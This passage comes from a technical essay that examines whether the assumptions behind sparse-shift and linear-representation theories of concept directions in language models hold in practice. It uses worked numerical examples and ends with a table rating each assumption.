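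Many steering targets are also simpler than weekdays. If a concept has only two values, a straight line always connects them. Linearity then means that the difference between the two values is the same whatever the other concepts are, and circular representations are irrelevant to that. The scattered differences in some of Braun and colleagues' datasets are more relevant, although changes in other concepts can also cause scatter.

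### Discrete concepts

The guarantee for sparse shifts also requires the concept changes to vary continuously in size, so that a mixed entry of the code isn't zero by accident. But many concepts in text have only a few values, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or whether a sentence is in English or French.

Suppose two concepts each change by +1, −1 or 0. Both change in 60% of the pairs, with the four combinations of signs equally common. Only the first changes in another 20%, and only the second changes in the remaining 20%. Each concept therefore changes without the other in some pairs, as the guarantee requires. We can compare the true shift $(\Delta c_1, \Delta c_2)$ with the mixed code $(\Delta c_1 + \Delta c_2,\ \Delta c_1 - \Delta c_2)$.

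| What changes | Share of pairs | Example of a true shift | Mixed code | Non-zero entries, true | Non-zero entries, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, same sign | 30% | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Both, opposite signs | 30% | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| One concept | 40% | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | | | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Both directions in the mixed code mix the two concepts, but the code is sparser than the true code. The correct limit, $\beta = 1.6$, therefore allows it.

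If the sizes varied continuously, a shift such as $(0.9, -1.2)$ would give $(-0.3, 2.1)$, and the mixed code would have two non-zero entries in every pair. Its average would then be 2, so the limit would exclude it. The sizes cannot vary continuously in a finite collection of texts, but Joshi and colleagues point to a weaker condition that is also sufficient.

Shifts probably vary in size even when concepts are discrete. Liu and colleagues treat concepts as discrete, but in their account the representation moves in proportion to the change in a concept's log-odds. That change depends on how strongly each text points to the concept, so it can take many values.

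But a little variation is not enough in practice, because training limits the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, not the number of non-zero entries. Suppose the two concept directions are perpendicular and, as in the real method, all directions have length 1. The sum then averages 1.6 for the true code and about 1.41 for the mixed one. Small variations in the sizes would remove the exact zeros, as the theorem requires, but would barely change these sums, so the method would still favor the mixed code.

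### How many concepts vary

The guarantee for sparse shifts holds only if the total number of concepts that vary across all the pairs is no greater than the number of dimensions. Joshi and colleagues' example pair, a "pretty pink round matte frame" and an "ugly grey round metallic frame", differs in three concepts. A thousand such pairs about spectacles might involve a few dozen concepts in total, well below the several thousand dimensions of most models. Random pairs from an encyclopedia could easily exceed the limit.

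We can check this assumption only in part. If it holds along with the others, the rank of the matrix of differences equals the number of varying concepts, so a low rank would be some evidence for it. But real activations have small differences in every dimension, so the measured rank depends on which ones we choose to ignore. The log-probability account makes the assumption harder to satisfy, because changes in very unlikely concepts count too.

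Park and colleagues' theory has the opposite difficulty, because it requires at least as many separable concepts as dimensions. The two requirements are compatible, since one applies to the concepts that vary in a set of pairs and the other applies to the concepts that the model represents. But having both guarantees requires a model that represents thousands of separable concepts and a set of pairs in which only some of those concepts vary.

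### Concepts that rarely change alone

The guarantee for sparse shifts doesn't need pairs that change a single concept, but each concept must stay fixed in some pairs while the others change. The guarantee allows concepts to be correlated, and Liu and colleagues allow them to cause one another in any way.

Causal links still create a problem for whoever writes the pairs. Take honesty and politeness in replies to someone who has written a bad essay. Suppose that making a reply more honest by 1 usually makes it less polite by 0.5. If we ask a writer to make each reply honest and change nothing else on purpose, the typical difference is

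$$\Delta z = a_{\text{honest}} - 0.5\,a_{\text{polite}}$$

More pairs of this kind won't remove politeness from the vector. The vector might be what we want if we are interested in everything that usually follows from honesty, but it is not the concept direction for honesty. To find that direction, we need pairs of replies that differ in honesty but are equally polite, such as a tactful admission that the essay needs a lot of work and an equally tactful lie that it is lovely. Such replies exist, so the two concepts are separable, but they will be uncommon unless someone asks for them.

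Rare exceptions may satisfy the theorem's assumptions but be of little practical use. Suppose that 50% of the pairs change only the length of a response, 49% change both its length and whether it is a refusal, and 1% change only whether it is a refusal. The true code has 1.49 non-zero entries on average. A code that replaces the length entry with the sum of the two has 1.50, and its direction for refusal also makes the response shorter. To exclude that code, we would have to set the limit on the average number of non-zero entries to within 0.01 of the true value, which nobody knows for real text.

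Length is easy to control because a writer can pad a short reply or trim a long one, but topic is harder. A harmless version of a request for help making a weapon has to either change the topic or ask about something like the history of weapons, which may also change the request's purpose and style. It may be impossible to change some concepts in a text without changing others, and then no pairs can separate their directions.

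### An assessment of each assumption

The verdicts below concern models as companies now train and release them, and pairs as researchers usually collect them.

| Assumption | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions equal the true distribution | False | A softmax can't produce zeros, and Pythia models matched their training data almost perfectly on only 20% of a balanced sample. Nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar representations. |
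| The context representations and token-vector differences span the space | Plausible | Models have many more tokens than dimensions, and anyone with the weights can check. Some directions may still be very weak. |
| Results for the final layer carry over to middle layers | Doubtful | The approximate theorem needs later layers that nearly preserve distances, and measurements on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that they don't. |
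| The model learned to predict natural text | False for chat models | Reinforcement learning changes the log-odds according to a reward. The assumption is reasonable for base models. |
| The representation is a linear function of the concepts | Doubtful | It may hold for concepts with two values or within a narrow domain, but the day of the week has no single direction. |
| Concept changes vary continuously in size | Doubtful | Many concepts have few values. Changes in log-odds may vary enough for the theorem, but the practical method can still prefer a mixed code. |
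| No more concepts vary than the model has dimensions | Plausible | This is likely for pairs on a narrow subject and unlikely for random pairs of texts. |
| Each concept stays fixed in some pairs while the others change | Doubtful | Writers can control length and often politeness, but some concepts seldom or never change separately from topic. |
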